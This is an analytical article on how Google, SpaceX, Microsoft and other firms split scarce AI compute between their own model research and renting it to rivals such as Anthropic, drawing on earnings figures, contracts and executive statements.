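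Four weeks is a short time, though, because engineers sometimes discover a bad change weeks after they make it. The share of recent changes they undo will probably rise. A 30% increase in changes could also come from splitting work into smaller pieces. And Google compared its engineers with themselves before the release, not with a group that kept the older model, so other things that changed that month could have affected the result. The gain is probably real, but it is hard to tell how large it is or how much research compute another one like it would take.

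Pichai accepted that companies can build good products on smaller models, which are faster and cheaper, and Google sells several of them. He also said that some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them to find better algorithms, such as those that need less memory. He has an incentive to say this, since he can't give his researchers all the compute they want. But if research has diminishing returns, some scarcity can do little harm even though most of the research budget is worth protecting.

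### What the cloud gets

Google Cloud does not appear to be starved of chips. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 103% from a year earlier, and its operating income roughly tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The table shows how Google Cloud grew, in billions of dollars. Two of the revenue figures are calculated from growth rates or margins.

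| Quarter | Cloud revenue | Operating margin | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 15.1 | 24% | 155 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 20.1 | 32.9% | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 24.8 | – | 514 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 30.7 | 36.2% | 567.7 |

The 2025 backlog figure comes from TipRanks' *Alphabet CEO touts ‘double-digit growth across every major part’ of business*. The latest figure covers all of Alphabet and comes from its quarterly filing, which Rijo (2026) examined in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

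Between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue grew 24% but the backlog grew only 10%, so the backlog went from about 5.2 years of revenue to 4.6. This fits Pichai's remark that customers can hardly get capacity for 2027, since a company with little capacity left to sell signs fewer contracts. Weaker demand would also produce these figures.

Part of the backlog comes from companies that Google partly owns. Anthropic's minimum commitment was $114.5 billion in its October filing. Another $16.8 billion comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. If Google counts all of Anthropic's minimum, the two make up about 23% of the backlog.

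Pichai said in April that Google Cloud was also getting half of Alphabet's capital spending, which funds new capacity, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. Alphabet expects to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Cloud's half would be about $100 billion this year, although it brings in only 24% of Alphabet's revenue.

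Some of the money pays for buildings and power, so half of the spending doesn't mean half of the chips. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, says it uses compute to sell Gemini to businesses, run Gemini inside Google's security and data tools, and rent out computing capacity. Only the rented capacity supplies Gemini's rivals, and Kurian didn't say how large it was.

### Chips for Anthropic

In October 2025 Alphabet told investors about a deal to supply Anthropic with one million TPUs, according to TipRanks' *Alphabet says seeing AI deliver real results across the company*. Anthropic has since agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of TPUs that investors buy for it, and expects to take more from 2028. Many of these chips will run in buildings that Google doesn't own. Google helps developers borrow for those buildings by promising to pay the rent if the tenant, often Fluidstack, can't.

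By the end of June 2026 Google had guaranteed up to $43.8 billion of rent, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes these guarantees as the way Google sells TPUs. They covered about ten projects with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, according to *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元* (张). At up to $34.5 billion a gigawatt, filling those projects would take up to $83 billion of TPUs. Google shares that money with Broadcom and the other suppliers, but the sum explains why its managers reportedly believe future TPU sales will far outweigh the guarantees.

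The guarantees have kept growing. Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*, found $48.0 billion of signed guarantees at the end of September and $27.7 billion more that Google had promised to sign. According to MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026), some of the new ones may be for Anthropic's leases with Nexus, a Texas developer to which banks led by Morgan Stanley planned to lend $15 billion. Rijo puts Alphabet's guarantees and similar promises at $98.5 billion, including support for power equipment.

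Google expects to pay very little of the $43.8 billion it has guaranteed. In June it valued the guarantees at $815 million, or 1.9% of that maximum, based on its own assumptions about tenants' default risk and how much it would recover. If it expected to recover half of the rent after a default, that value would imply a default risk of about 4%. Google would also take over the halls of a tenant that failed, and halls with power are valuable to Google because it names power as its main long-run limit.

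Most of these tenants probably depend on the same customer, Anthropic, which weakens the estimate. If Anthropic couldn't pay, several guarantees would fall due together, while Google's backlog shrank and its Anthropic shares lost value. The halls would probably also be worth less, because a slump bad enough to ruin Anthropic would leave other companies with spare capacity. The $815 million may be a fair average, but Google is likely to pay either almost nothing or a lot.

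Google has also begun to sell TPUs for customers to put in their own data centres. It made its first deliveries in the second quarter of 2026, earned a little revenue from them and expects more in 2027. Kurian said trading firms want the chips close to the exchanges to avoid delays, and national laboratories have too much data to move to the cloud. Pichai said sales would grow only as far as supply and the needs of Google's own frontier models allow.

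### Why a short company sells to a rival

Google is so short of compute that it rents GPUs from SpaceX, yet it still supplies one of Gemini's strongest competitors. Kurian defended this in April mainly by arguing that if Google made TPUs only for itself, it would make fewer of them and get worse terms from suppliers. A 1% saving on a $200 billion annual budget would be $2 billion, but the real saving would be smaller because chips are only part of the budget.

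He added that Google's own demand falls at night, when fewer people use Search and Gemini, so outside customers can use chips that would otherwise sit idle. This is a good reason to sell spare hours at short notice, but it doesn't explain a contract with Anthropic that runs until 2033.

Volume could help Google more during a shortage, because suppliers that can't serve everyone probably give a large, steady buyer more wafers and memory than a small one. If Anthropic's orders bring Google extra TPUs, supplying Anthropic takes few chips away from Gemini. But if TSMC and the memory makers would have given Google the same amount anyway, every TPU that goes to Anthropic is one that Gemini can't have. Google hasn't disclosed enough about its supply contracts to show which is closer to the truth.

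Kurian called it "overly simplistic" to think that giving chips to one business means taking them from another. He pointed out that putting TPUs in other companies' buildings changes how much capital Google needs. His point holds for capital, and for buildings and power that Google couldn't have used itself. But he also said that TPUs in outside buildings come from the same global allocation as the rest. Over the next year or two, when the supply of chips is nearly fixed, Pichai's view that Google faces a trade-off is more convincing than Kurian's view.

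Money is a better reason to sell compute than it was a few years ago. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, and its free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, was minus $9.1 billion. In June it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares. If half of the quarter's capital spending was for Cloud, Cloud needed about $26 billion and made $11 billion in profit. Adding back depreciation, an expense that uses no cash, would narrow that gap but probably not close it. So renting out chips in Google's own data centres probably uses more cash than it currently brings in. Selling TPUs into other companies' buildings brings in cash sooner, because the customer or its lenders pay for the chips and someone else pays for the building. Google's rent guarantees make more of those sales possible.

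Google also made some of its promises before it knew how short of chips it would be. When Alphabet announced Anthropic's deal for a million TPUs in October 2025, businesses were using 7 billion tokens a minute through Gemini's programming interface. By April they were using 16 billion. Google can't take the promised chips back without breaking its contract, and Pichai said that Cloud's plans take account of existing commitments, according to EconoTimes. Putting research first therefore mostly hurts customers who haven't signed yet, rather than early signers such as Anthropic.

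Google owns shares in Anthropic, so it recovers part of what it loses when Claude wins a customer from Gemini. In early November it also had an option to buy up to $10 billion more at the price of Anthropic's share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Any purchase would be deducted from the financing that Google had separately agreed to provide, so using the option would change the form of Google's support more than its size.

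Shares in other companies are an unreliable source of income, though. Alphabet reported an $8.7 billion paper loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter, which the technology analyst Luke Lango attributed to its stake in SpaceX. A year earlier it had reported a gain of $10.7 billion.

### Rent out more, or sell Anthropic less?

Some investment banks and corporate technology chiefs have argued that Google should rent out far more of its TPUs. As 龙 describes their case, extra spending on frontier models now brings smaller and smaller gains, and light models such as Gemini Flash are good enough for most businesses, so Google would earn more by renting out its chips at high prices and becoming the next Nvidia. For a time, some investors believed Google had quietly given up on the frontier.

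Cloud's growth and 36% margin support this view, but that view covers only what Gemini earns as a product. It leaves out Search, which brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, about twice as much as Cloud. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after the results, partly because Search's growth had slowed to 12%. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote that investors feared AI was hurting Search. If people move from searching to asking an AI system, Google needs that system to be Gemini. Losing 5% of Search's revenue would cost about $12.7 billion a year, as much as Google could earn by renting out 126,000 GPUs at the price it pays SpaceX. Whether a slightly weaker Gemini would cost Google that much is a guess, but the risk is large enough to justify a good deal of research.

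Customers used almost 25 trillion Argon tokens in the first 72 hours after its launch, about three times as many as Gemini 3.0 attracted. The news site that published 龙's account had also reported that Argon's promotional price was only a fifth of its competitors'. The high use might suggest that customers want more than a good-enough model, but at that price it doesn't show that they would pay enough to cover the cost of frontier research.

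Other critics worry about Google's sales to its rival Anthropic. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asked Kurian whether it was still a win for Google if Anthropic took deals from Gemini. Kurian answered that Google earns money from many parts of its technology and doesn't see the choice as "a zero sum". That is a fairly good answer about lost sales, since Google collects rent either way, but it doesn't address research. Pichai's best reason for keeping chips at DeepMind is that strong models help to build stronger ones, and the same must be true at Anthropic. If he is right, renting out TPUs that help Anthropic develop the next Claude could hurt Google much more than the rent helps it.

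Google had already signed its contract with Anthropic by the spring of 2026, when a refusal to sell would have hurt Anthropic most. Breaking the contract would hurt Google's reputation with its other cloud customers, and Anthropic could in time buy compute elsewhere. Anthropic also expects extra TPU capacity from 2028, but the amount isn't settled. The case for selling less is strongest for that capacity, especially if Google comes to believe that research compute decides which lab leads.

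### Gemini under the rule

Gemini 3 was a success when Google launched it in late 2025, and Pichai called it a major milestone in the *Q4 earnings call*. Google soon had to restrict free access to it. By April 2026, Thompson observed that people in the industry were talking mostly about Claude and OpenAI's Codex and little about Gemini. In July, Pichai admitted that Google needed to improve at coding but denied that it was losing the AI race (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*).

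Selling chips to Anthropic may have slowed Gemini's coding work, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Anthropic was itself short of compute that spring, while Google had its own chips, first claim on them and far more cash. A lab's choice of what to train its models for probably mattered more. Some of Google's supply was also late. S&P Global (2026) said Google's first-quarter capital spending was lower than analysts expected mainly because of the timing of TPU and GPU installations and data-centre construction, while demand exceeded capacity for some kinds of cloud work.

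Google's leaders divide the chips in regular meetings, where Kurian said he and other executives work with Pichai to balance Cloud's needs against those of DeepMind and the consumer products. Kurian has a stake in the outcome, since his team delivers infrastructure for all of Alphabet and he also runs the business that rents it out. When Thompson asked what the meetings were like, Kurian gave no example of a decision that had gone against either side. Pichai's statement in October that DeepMind comes first is the clearest public account of how Google resolves these disagreements.

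The rule puts Gemini research ahead of both Cloud and the Gemini app, which has grown from 650 million to 1 billion monthly users in a year. Launches make serving users harder because, according to Kurian, every Google product moves to a new version of Gemini within the same hour. Demand from Search, the app and business customers can then rise at once.

That appears to have happened with Argon, which averaged about 5.8 billion tokens a minute in its first 72 hours, more than a third of what Kurian had reported for Gemini in April. Pichai said Google was short of capacity while serving this traffic, though he didn't say which users had to wait or what limits they faced. The low promotional price probably made the shortage worse. In Futurum's November survey, some companies using Gemini reported that limits had held up their work, but they were about half as likely to do so as companies using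 Claude.

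## Why does SpaceX rent its data centres to Grok's rivals?

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, also makes Grok, a competitor to Google's Gemini. Google rents some GPUs from SpaceX to serve its business customers, and Anthropic rents even more from SpaceX. Google gives its own research first claim on its compute, whereas Musk has reportedly told his AI staff to judge chips by the money they earn.

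### How a rocket company came to own Colossus

Musk's AI company, xAI, built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, to train Grok. Alderson says it took 122 days to build, while the big cloud companies typically take years over such projects. xAI later built Colossus II, so the original is now known as Colossus 1.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI had bought the social network X a year earlier, so SpaceX's AI unit earns money from advertising as well as from Grok. Musk controlled all three companies and was due to hold about 82% of SpaceX's votes after its June share sale, so the decision to rent out chips was in practice his.

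Musk was reluctant to rent to rivals at first, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. But Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in early May, Google signed a contract on 5 June, and SpaceX held talks with Microsoft over the summer.

### Why Colossus 1 suited Claude better than Grok

Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for its own models. SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The network equipment was ageing, and the site held several generations of Nvidia chips.

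Both problems matter because thousands of chips training one model must stay synchronized. Each group of chips works on a different batch of data, and after every step the groups combine their corrections to the weights. No group can start the next step until the combined corrections arrive.

Old network equipment could slow a training run badly even if the sites were next door to each other, because each step requires sending so much data. If a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes two bytes, a group has to send 2 terabytes after every step. That takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit per second, but only 0.16 seconds over a link with a hundred times the capacity. Distance alone probably wasn't the problem, since light crosses 10 miles of glass fibre in about 80 millionths of a second and a training step on a large model can take seconds.

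Mixed chips cause a different delay, because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes. Suppose every chip gets an equal share of the work, and the older half of the chips take one second while the newer half take half a second. The newer chips then sit idle half the time, and the site does only two thirds of the work it could. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but then they have to rebalance the memory and the network traffic. SpaceX's newer sites avoid this by using only Blackwell chips.

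Serving suffers much less from either fault, because a small group of identical chips in one room can answer a request without waiting for the rest of the site. Anthropic wanted the site for serving, and its software already ran on several kinds of chip, so the site was worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, whose own model had fewer customers.

The speed of the handover supports Bloomberg's account. Anthropic could use the site quickly enough to lift its usage limits in early May, which would have been hard if SpaceX had been in the middle of a large training run there. But the site could also have been empty because SpaceX had built more than Grok needed. Alderson suggested this in June, before Bloomberg's report, and thought demand for Grok was probably well below what xAI had planned for.

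### The contracts

Anthropic rented more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 and then extended the deal to Colossus 2, according to Verdict. The table shows the terms that SpaceX disclosed before its share sale.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | May 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Full fee starts | After a ramp in May and June 2026 | October 2026 |
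| Capacity | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus II | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with CPUs and memory |
| Ends | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Early exit | Either side, on 90 days' notice | Either side, on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 |
| Value if it runs to the end | Nearly $45 billion | About $30 billion |

SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), gives a single monthly fee for Anthropic's capacity at both sites. The estimate of $7.80 per GPU-hour is probably somewhat too high, because it was calculated as if the fee covered Colossus 1 alone.

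The $75 billion total also overstates what SpaceX can count on. SpaceX reported $14.1 billion of contracted sales, less than a fifth of that total, from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At the full fees, the two customers would pay about $10 billion by the end of December and about $17 billion by the end of March 2027, so the $14.1 billion probably excludes most of the years in which they are free to leave.

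Google negotiated an additional right to end the contract, after a month's grace, if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). Particle News adds that Google could instead accept fewer GPUs and pay proportionally less.

That clause may explain why reports of Google's fee differ. SpaceX's filing sets it at $920 million a month, and *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) still cited that figure from the filing on 28 November. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026), summarising reporting by The New York Times, gives about $800 million. The filing is the better evidence of what Google agreed to pay. Google may be paying less if SpaceX delivered fewer chips than it promised, and $800 million would be the proportional fee for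 about 96,000 GPUs. This is a guess, and it can't be checked against the third-quarter accounts because the full fee only started in October.

Anthropic has rented much more since May. Once SpaceX has delivered everything, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the original fee. At $11.50 to $15.50 per GPU-hour, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent roughly 160,000 to 220,000 more GPUs, which would bring the two customers' total to around half a million.

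At Colossus 1's power draw per GPU, half a million GPUs would need about 0.7 gigawatts. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of compute at the end of June, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). The rentals could therefore equal half of the June capacity, or more, because newer chips draw more power. SpaceX may now rent out a smaller share, since it has built more capacity and Anthropic was reportedly handing chips back in late November.

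The faults at Colossus 1 can't fully explain why SpaceX rents to rivals. Some of Anthropic's capacity is at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 in May. The chips there would have been much more useful to Grok than the mix of chips in the older building.

### What the rent does for SpaceX's accounts

The table shows the AI unit's results in billions of dollars. SpaceX renamed the unit Super Intelligence in the third quarter.

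| 2026 | Revenue | Paid by Anthropic | Anthropic's share of revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | – | None | – | −2.47 | – |
| Second quarter | 2.56 | About 1.5 | About 60% | −1.26 | 15.8 |
| Third quarter | 7.56 | 5.03 | 67% | About +1.0 | 16.4 |

SpaceX doesn't name Anthropic as the customer behind these payments. It disclosed that "Customer B" accounted for 19.5% of its total second-quarter revenue, as The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* noted. That is about $1.5 billion, nearly all of the $1.6 billion that the new cloud agreements brought in that quarter. For the third quarter, Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic.

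Rent made up more than 67% of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue if SpaceX had begun delivering to Google at the reduced fee. The upper limit is 93%, the share from a category called solutions and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), SpaceX took $7.02 billion in that category and $538 million from advertising. But the category also appears to include Grok subscriptions and Cursor, a coding start-up that SpaceX bought in August, which would put the true share well below 93%.

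The AI unit's third-quarter operating profit in the table is an estimate. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which $2.37 billion came from its satellite-internet unit, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The remaining $0.42 billion is the combined result of the AI and space units. By the same subtraction, the space unit lost roughly $0.6 billion in the second quarter. If it lost about as much in the third quarter, the AI unit made about $1.0 billion, after losing $1.26 billion in the second.

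Rent could turn a loss into a profit this quickly because SpaceX had already paid for many of the chips. Alderson estimated that electricity for 300 megawatts costs at most about $160 million a year, compared with $15 billion of rent from Anthropic. Most of the other costs, such as depreciation, are the same whether the chips are in use or idle.

The rent covers only a small part of the cost of new construction, though. SpaceX spent about $32 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the two quarters, and Anthropic paid it about $6.6 billion, about a fifth of that. S&P Global (2026) found that second-quarter spending was 47.5% above analysts' expectations. Most of the money has to come from elsewhere, including the June share sale, in which SpaceX offered about $75 billion of shares.

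SpaceX's executives told investors that each AI investment pays for itself within a year. This is plausible for a chip rented out all year at Google's price, which would bring in about $100,000. A data centre costs up to $50 billion per gigawatt, or roughly $70,000 to $100,000 per GPU, depending on how much power each GPU draws. But the investment would not pay for itself within a year if rents fell by half or if SpaceX used the chips for research.

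SpaceX may also have signed the contracts to help its share sale. It disclosed Google's deal only about a week before its shares were due to start trading, according to The Next Web. Alderson pointed out that Google is a major shareholder in SpaceX and so would gain from a higher valuation. He also wondered whether Musk was supplying Anthropic to hurt OpenAI, which he was fighting in court. These motives may have played some part, but Anthropic paid SpaceX more than $5 billion in a single quarter after the sale, which is more than a deal designed mainly to impress investors would need.

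### What Musk told his staff

Musk spoke to Cursor's staff by video in August, on the day SpaceX announced that it had completed its $60 billion purchase of the start-up. He told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

The New York Times gave a fuller account on 23 November. In Kitson's summary, Musk worried internally that his own AI development was lagging. He pressed his engineers to pay more attention to revenue per GPU than to technical benchmarks, to keep the company out of financial difficulty. He also briefly renamed an internal group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to the headline of International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

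Kitson names nobody who saw the chat or heard the remarks, so this account is less certain than the figures in SpaceX's filings. The August meeting makes it more believable, because Musk had already said much the same to a large audience. He changed the chat's name only briefly, and it could have been a joke or a way to goad the engineers.

SpaceX was in no immediate financial difficulty. It had about $100 billion of cash and securities in the summer, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*. That would cover about five quarters of capital spending at the third quarter's rate of $19.6 billion for the whole company, even if the business brought in nothing. But Gerut reports that analysts expect spending to rise from about $70 billion this year to $197 billion in 2028, and debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. SpaceX could run short of money in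 a few years if its chips don't earn enough.

Grok brings in much less revenue per GPU than renting to Anthropic does. In the second quarter, the AI unit's sales outside the new cloud agreements, including advertising on X, came to less than $1 billion. Anthropic's original contract is worth $3.75 billion every three months at the full fee and uses perhaps a quarter of the capacity SpaceX had in June. The comparison is a little unfair to Grok, because SpaceX had only just installed some of its chips and was using others for training.

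Revenue per GPU is also a poor way to decide how much research to do, since a manager who followed it strictly would rent out every training chip. It makes more sense when used only to compare products already on sale, for example to check whether a video tool brings in enough to justify the chips it uses.

SpaceX cut most of the team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. Around 60 people lost their jobs within a week in November, according to people familiar with the situation cited in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Kitson instead dates the end of the Imagine team to September, when SpaceX also closed its AI tutoring programme. There may have been two rounds of cuts, or Kitson's summary may have merged separate events.

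SpaceX moved the staff of another project, Digital Optimus, to Grok's core functions, which looks more like concentrating on its main model than abandoning it. OpenAI made a similar choice when it dropped Sora partly to free compute, and few people saw that as a retreat from the frontier.

### Did renting weaken Grok, or did a weak Grok lead to renting?

The argument that renting left Grok short of compute starts with how much SpaceX rents out. If tenants use the equivalent of half of SpaceX's June capacity, Grok's researchers have far fewer chips than they could have had. Alderson wrote in June that the rentals looked like "a serious retreat" from the frontier. The cuts to Grok's products came after the rentals grew, as we would expect if the rentals had caused a shortage.

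The opposite argument is that Grok was already behind, and the rent paid for chips SpaceX couldn't use well. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the rent as income from "dormant capacity". It also argues that Anthropic wouldn't be renting these servers if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage. This second argument is weak, because in May Anthropic was short enough of compute to rent from almost anyone. SpaceX's willingness to rent out a whole site is better evidence about Grok.

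For the spring, the dates favour the second argument. SpaceX had difficulties with Colossus 1 before the first rental, and several of xAI's founding researchers had already left, including Igor Babuschkin in August 2025. When Musk told Cursor's staff in August 2026 that the AI unit was behind, SpaceX had been renting out chips for only three months. A frontier model takes months to plan, train and test, so the models on sale in August mostly reflected decisions and compute from before May.

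The later rentals are harder to defend as a use for idle chips. Anthropic's bill more than doubled after May, and the extra chips can't all have come from an old site with a poor network. SpaceX could have used chips at its newer sites to train Grok, or to run the many smaller experiments that don't need a huge linked cluster. Renting them out may well be slowing Grok now, even though it didn't cause the original gap. It is too early to see any slowdown in Grok's models, and nobody outside SpaceX knows how many chips its researchers have.

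Renting also helps Grok by giving SpaceX money for more data centres. Musk told investors in August that SpaceX would have up to 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Axios. But at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, going from 1.4 to 10 gigawatts could cost around $430 billion. At the third quarter's pace, the AI unit would spend about $100 billion by the end of 2027. SpaceX therefore looks very unlikely to reach 10 gigawatts unless customers or lenders pay for most of it. SpaceX plans to invest $74 billion in new sites in Texas and Arizona, Kitson reports.

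In a passage Willison reproduced, SpaceX told investors in May that it could use its compute for its own products, such as Grok 5, while renting "select compute capacity" to others. That was before Anthropic's bill more than doubled, so it doesn't prove much about the autumn. Buying Cursor for $60 billion is stronger evidence that Musk still wants to compete. The price is about nine times what Anthropic paid SpaceX through September, and Cursor gives SpaceX a product that programmers already use.

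Early 2027 will provide a better test, because SpaceX can then give Google 90 days' notice. If Musk thinks Grok can make better use of the chips Google rents, he can have them back by about the spring. For now he seems to be moving towards renting Google more compute. Kowalski reports that Musk said in late November that Google wanted more. But he has a reason to say so, since rental prices are falling and Google can also give notice on the same date.

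## How do Microsoft, Amazon and Meta split their capacity?

Microsoft and Amazon rented out computing capacity long before the AI boom. Unlike SpaceX, they already have thousands of customers who will take whatever capacity the two companies' own models don't use. Meta has spent heavily on data centres but has no such customers. The table compares the three companies from July to September 2026.

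| | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | $33.2 billion (Azure) | $46.0 billion (AWS) | No cloud business |
| Growth in a year | 48% | 39% | – |
| Backlog | $677 billion | $578 billion | – |
| Capital spending | $45.2 billion | $75.9 billion | Nearly double a year earlier |

The Azure figures come from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Microsoft had never before published Azure's revenue for a single quarter, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026). The backlogs aren't quite comparable, because Microsoft's includes orders for Office and its other business software.

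### Microsoft puts Copilot first

On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said new GPUs go first to the company's own products, Microsoft 365 Copilot (the AI assistant in Office) and GitHub Copilot (its coding assistant). Research and product development come second, and Azure gets the remainder.

Hood also said that if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online between July and December 2025, its growth "would have been over 40" per cent, compared with the reported 39 per cent.

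The lost revenue was probably small that quarter. Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, up 41%, so it averaged about $18 billion a quarter the year before. Each percentage point of growth was therefore worth roughly $180 million a quarter. "Over 40" could mean one extra point or several. Some of the GPUs had been running for only a few weeks, so the lost revenue over a full year would be larger. Hood's figure also excludes the older GPUs that Microsoft was already using for Copilot and research.

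Because of this ranking, Azure's growth is an unreliable measure of demand. Hood suggested that investors treat the Azure forecast as an "allocated capacity guide", meaning that it depends on how many chips Microsoft gives Azure as well as on customer demand.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the order by saying that Microsoft wants the best mix of long-term customers, not to maximise just one business. Copilot comes first even though it earns less than Azure today. It had just over 30 million paid seats in July, which would bring in about $11 billion a year at the original list price of $30 a month, or roughly a tenth of Azure's revenue. Many large customers probably pay less.

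Microsoft also earned nothing extra from some of the use it prioritized. GitHub Copilot's customers paid mostly flat fees until June 2026, and Microsoft (2026) acknowledged on its July call that their growing use had reduced its margins. Anthropic had the same problem with its subscribers and limited their use. Microsoft began charging by usage, and margins improved before the quarter ended. Before the change, some GPU-hours that went to Copilot would probably have earned more in Azure.

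Microsoft puts research second when it allocates capacity, while Google puts it first. Microsoft gives up less by delaying its own research because it has rights to OpenAI's models, at least for as long as the partnership lasts. On the April call, it described the technology it gets from its partnerships as free "for a long time".

The ranking mostly affects customers who haven't signed a long contract. Hood said that customers had already signed up for many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, for most of the chips' useful lives, so new and smaller Azure customers are the most likely to wait. In July, executives told Business Insider that Microsoft was serving Copilot before Azure customers while raising its cloud sales quotas by 30% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). Hood had already said publicly that Copilot came first, but the quota increase rests on the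 executives' word. It suggests that Microsoft was asking its salespeople to sell more of something it couldn't fully supply.

Even so, Azure's growth rose from 39% in the last quarter of 2025 to 40%, 43% and then 48% in the three quarters that followed. Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity between April and June. Hood also credited engineers who got more work out of the existing machines, and said Azure sold the extra capacity almost at once. Microsoft had warned in April that it would be short of capacity through at least 2026, and that its own products and Azure would keep competing for it.

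Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Late deliveries may explain part of the gap. Microsoft told investors that some rented GPUs were arriving late, and it counts the full value of some leases when they begin.

### How Microsoft lost its exclusive deal with OpenAI

OpenAI is the Azure customer that matters most to this split. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider when it invested $1 billion in July 2019, and kept that right when it invested billions more in January 2023. This suited both companies while OpenAI's needs were modest. By 2025, to remain the exclusive supplier, Microsoft would have had to build all the capacity OpenAI wanted or limit its most valuable partner.

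Microsoft gave up its rights in stages. In January 2025 it exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity for a right of first refusal, which let it offer to supply that capacity before OpenAI went elsewhere. In October 2025 it gave up that right too, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft was still the only cloud company allowed to sell access to OpenAI's models through an API. That exclusivity ended in 2026, and one day later OpenAI's models appeared on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using many companies' models, according to a GeekWire headline linked from Bishop (2026), *Amazon earnings preview*.

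Nadella seemed content to lose some of this business. On the October 2025 call, he said that Microsoft had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run, and that he felt better the day after each refusal, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. It is hard to tell how much of this was choice, because Microsoft was short of capacity and might not have been able to accept all of OpenAI's orders.

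The new agreement brought Microsoft a very large order. In January 2026 OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, or about $281 billion. When an analyst asked how durable that was, Hood pointed to the other 55%, which came from a wide range of customers. By the end of June the backlog was $678 billion, and Microsoft said that all the growth in the previous three months had come from customers other than frontier labs. The backlog then stayed almost flat through September.

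A year later, Nadella openly criticized clouds that rely on a few AI labs. On the October 2026 call, he said that selling a lot of capacity to "like four customers" could produce a few quarters of growth but was "not a business" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He would still take large orders if the price was right. Microsoft's revenue supports his view, since nearly 90% of its $214 billion of cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier labs. The company's backlog is weaker support because so much of it belonged to OpenAI in January. As Microsoft delivers that capacity, it will probably depend more on one lab than it does now.

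Press reports also described talks in the summer of 2026 about Microsoft leasing capacity from SpaceX. A lease would have made sense if Microsoft had uses worth more than SpaceX's high rents, or if it wanted to keep promises to Azure customers while its own sites were delayed. Microsoft already rents from neoclouds, so the lease would have been a bigger step for SpaceX.

### Microsoft's own models

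By July 2026 Microsoft had announced more than a dozen new models that year in its MAI family, for images, voice, coding and security, along with MAI Thinking 1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Microsoft presents the MAI models mainly as a way to cut costs. Nadella said one of its small coding models matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at much lower cost.

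He also said that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash did better on security work than Mythos, a much larger Anthropic model, at half the cost. But Microsoft's model ran in a system of several cooperating agents, and Nadella didn't say whether Mythos did too. Both results are Microsoft's own and cover narrow tasks. They don't suggest that Microsoft has a frontier model, and GitHub Copilot still relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for its most advanced features.

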